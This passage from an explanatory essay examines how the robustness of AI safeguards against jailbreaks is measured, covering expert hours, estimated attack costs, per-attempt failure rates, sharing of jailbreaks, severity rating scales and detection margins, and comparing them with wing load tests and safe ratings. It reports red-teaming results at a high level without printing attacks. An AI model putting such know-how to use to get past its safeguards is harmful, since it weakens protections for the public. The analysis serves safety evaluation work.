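The first two rows come from one test of each system. The roughly fortyfold difference is probably real, partly because testers exploited a publicly known weakness in the first system but needed a new technique for the second. But another team might have needed three hours or 20 for the second system, so the difference between six hours and seven means little. The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the test, but that the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

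A single figure can't describe a whole model because, as with the Comet's cabin, its strength depends on which failure the tester has in mind. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies had put most of their effort into a few dangerous subjects.

The time testers need to break a safeguard also depends on their access. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. An equally skilled outsider would probably have taken longer, so the measured time is a cautious estimate for one person, but it may not be cautious for thousands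 of people working for months. British and American government testers had early versions of Anthropic's safeguards and still found some weaknesses only after release.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate AI programs that screen for harmful material. In Anthropic's tests, a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts by people to find a universal jailbreak, but it was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing. The updated version raised refusals by only 0.38 per cent and was similarly robust on artificial test cases. The thousands of hours of human testing apply only to the prototype.

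Adding margin to an AI safeguard leads to more refusals, much as strengthening a wing adds weight. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless and low-risk requests that its cybersecurity classifiers block because they resemble dangerous ones. It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. The margin is the gap between where the classifier starts blocking requests and where Anthropic thinks they become dangerous. It helps with borderline requests that the classifier misjudges, but a jailbreak that makes a dangerous request look plainly innocent can still get through.

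### Dollars and attempts

Measuring expert time is expensive and hard to repeat, so some testers automate the attacks. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, compared four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, and estimated how much an attacker using its software would spend to find one. According to its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the tests used 1,000 random attacks and 500 guided by experts.

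| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |

The last two figures are statistical lower bounds, much as the load that the 787's wing withstood without breaking is a lower bound on its strength. In a simplified calculation, if each random attack had a 0.3 per cent chance of working, the chance that all 1,000 would fail is 0.997^1000, or about 5 per cent. The true rate is therefore probably lower, which would mean that an attacker needs more than 330 attempts on average. But the bound applies only to attackers who draw at random from the same collection of attacks. For some models, expert guidance multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI calls the result for the two strongest models "not a certificate of safety".

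Another approach is to report how well a model resists attack as the number of attempts grows. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Of published safeguard tests, this comes closest to raising the load on a wing step by step. The attacking programs adapted to the model's answers, and OpenAI had kept them out of Astra's training. The test covered only the main model, without the classifiers and other protections that accompany it in use.

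Even a safeguard with a small failure rate is likely to fail under enough repeated attacks. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, put the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 49 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. But they aren't independent, because some requests may fail every time and an attacker can learn from each refusal.

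Tests can also exaggerate how much a new model improves on older ones. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI warns in the system card that attackers built its fixed tests to beat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. If the same is true of the cyber tests, the gap overstates the improvement.

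None of these measures simply tracks general capability. The UK institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and the institute thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters much more. A developer can't expect a more capable model to have stronger safeguards, so resistance to attack needs its own test, even though the result looks like an ordinary measure of strength.

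### When the load reacts to the structure

An attacker looks for a safeguard's weak point, whereas gusts hit a wing without regard to where it is weak. Even the Army pilots of the 1920s, who put higher loads on better aircraft, weren't trying to break them. Suppose a safeguard has 100 independent places where it could fail, each with a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw. An event that strikes one place at random has a 1 per cent chance of hitting a flaw. An attacker who can try every place succeeds if any of them has a flaw, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent.

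Attackers can share jailbreaks. If one expert spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people copy it, the average effort is about 25 seconds each. Some of the jailbreaks that worked in FAR.AI's tests used components from public forums and code repositories, and FAR.AI thinks a person could find these components in about 15 minutes. The UK institute expects that a novice would need far longer than an expert to develop an attack like the one that took seven hours, but this is reassuring only if the novice can't copy an existing attack.

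Publishing a test can therefore change its result. A report on how a wing broke doesn't weaken other wings, but publishing the details of a jailbreak weakens every copy of the model until the developer fixes the problem. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks accounts for this by scoring how easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak, along with how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easily someone can turn it into a working attack. A technique scores zero for ease of access if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, but it gets the full score once it is public.

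The rating can also change because of outside events. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became known in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a common rating system for jailbreaks that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November 2026. A shared scale would help companies and governments agree on how serious a breach is, though someone would have to keep the ratings up to date.

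They would also have to agree on what counts as a breach, which is harder to judge than whether a wing has snapped. In June 2026, a researcher claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5's safeguards soon after its release. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic rejected the claim, saying that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and the rest contained only general information from public sources.

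Attackers' tools improve, so a measurement of a safeguard's strength should include its date. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI retested it against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and attacked it with its newest automated attackers, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). For GPT-5.6, the company had used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to search for jailbreaks, Forkast reports. That is about 80 years on a single chip. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break may be a formidable obstacle to one person but a small one to someone with a data centre.

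Strengthening one model's safeguards may just send attackers to another model. An attacker who can choose among the four models in FAR.AI's comparison needs to spend only $58, however well the other three are defended. FAR.AI concludes that the security of the whole field depends heavily on its weakest widely available models. This somewhat overstates the problem if the best-defended models are also the most dangerous, because an attacker who switches to a less well-defended model gets less help. The problem is serious where several models can do the same harm.

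### The comparison with locks and safes

People have long had to measure defences against intelligent opponents. A safe's rating may state that it withstood skilled attackers with specified tools for 15 or 30 minutes. Burglars also look for weak points, exchange techniques and buy better drills, yet people still find the ratings useful. On this view, expert hours are a valid measure of strength, as long as they are not expected to behave like a unit of force such as the kilonewton.

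The reply is a good one, but a safe's rating is useful mainly because the owner can compare it with something. If guards arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, a 30-minute safe gives them twice the time they need. The same calculation would work for a language model whose developer watches for attacks. Suppose an attacker needs seven hours to find a jailbreak, and the developer usually detects such attempts and closes the account within two:

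margin = 7 ÷ 2 − 1 = 2.5

If detection takes ten hours, the same safeguard has a margin of 7 ÷ 10 − 1, or −0.3. Published tests mostly report how long an attack takes but not how long detection takes. A developer could improve the margin by detecting attacks sooner as well as by making them harder, an advantage a wing's designer doesn't have.

The comparison with safes becomes weaker after the first breach. A burglar who has opened one safe must usually start drilling again at the next, but a universal jailbreak can work immediately for anyone who has it. From then on, safety depends on how quickly the developer can find and fix the weakness. A fix may be impossible for open-weight models, because anyone can download one, run it on their own computer and disable its safeguards, and the developer can't repair those copies.

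The UK institute argues that safeguards can create an "adaptation buffer", though it doesn't expect them to prevent all misuse. This buffer is the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and the point when malicious people can readily use it, during which governments and companies can prepare. It differs from the buffers that developers keep below a capability threshold, which aren't lengths of time. The institute's report put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap also holds for a particular dangerous capability, even an unbreakable safeguard on the leading model would provide a buffer of about eight months at most.
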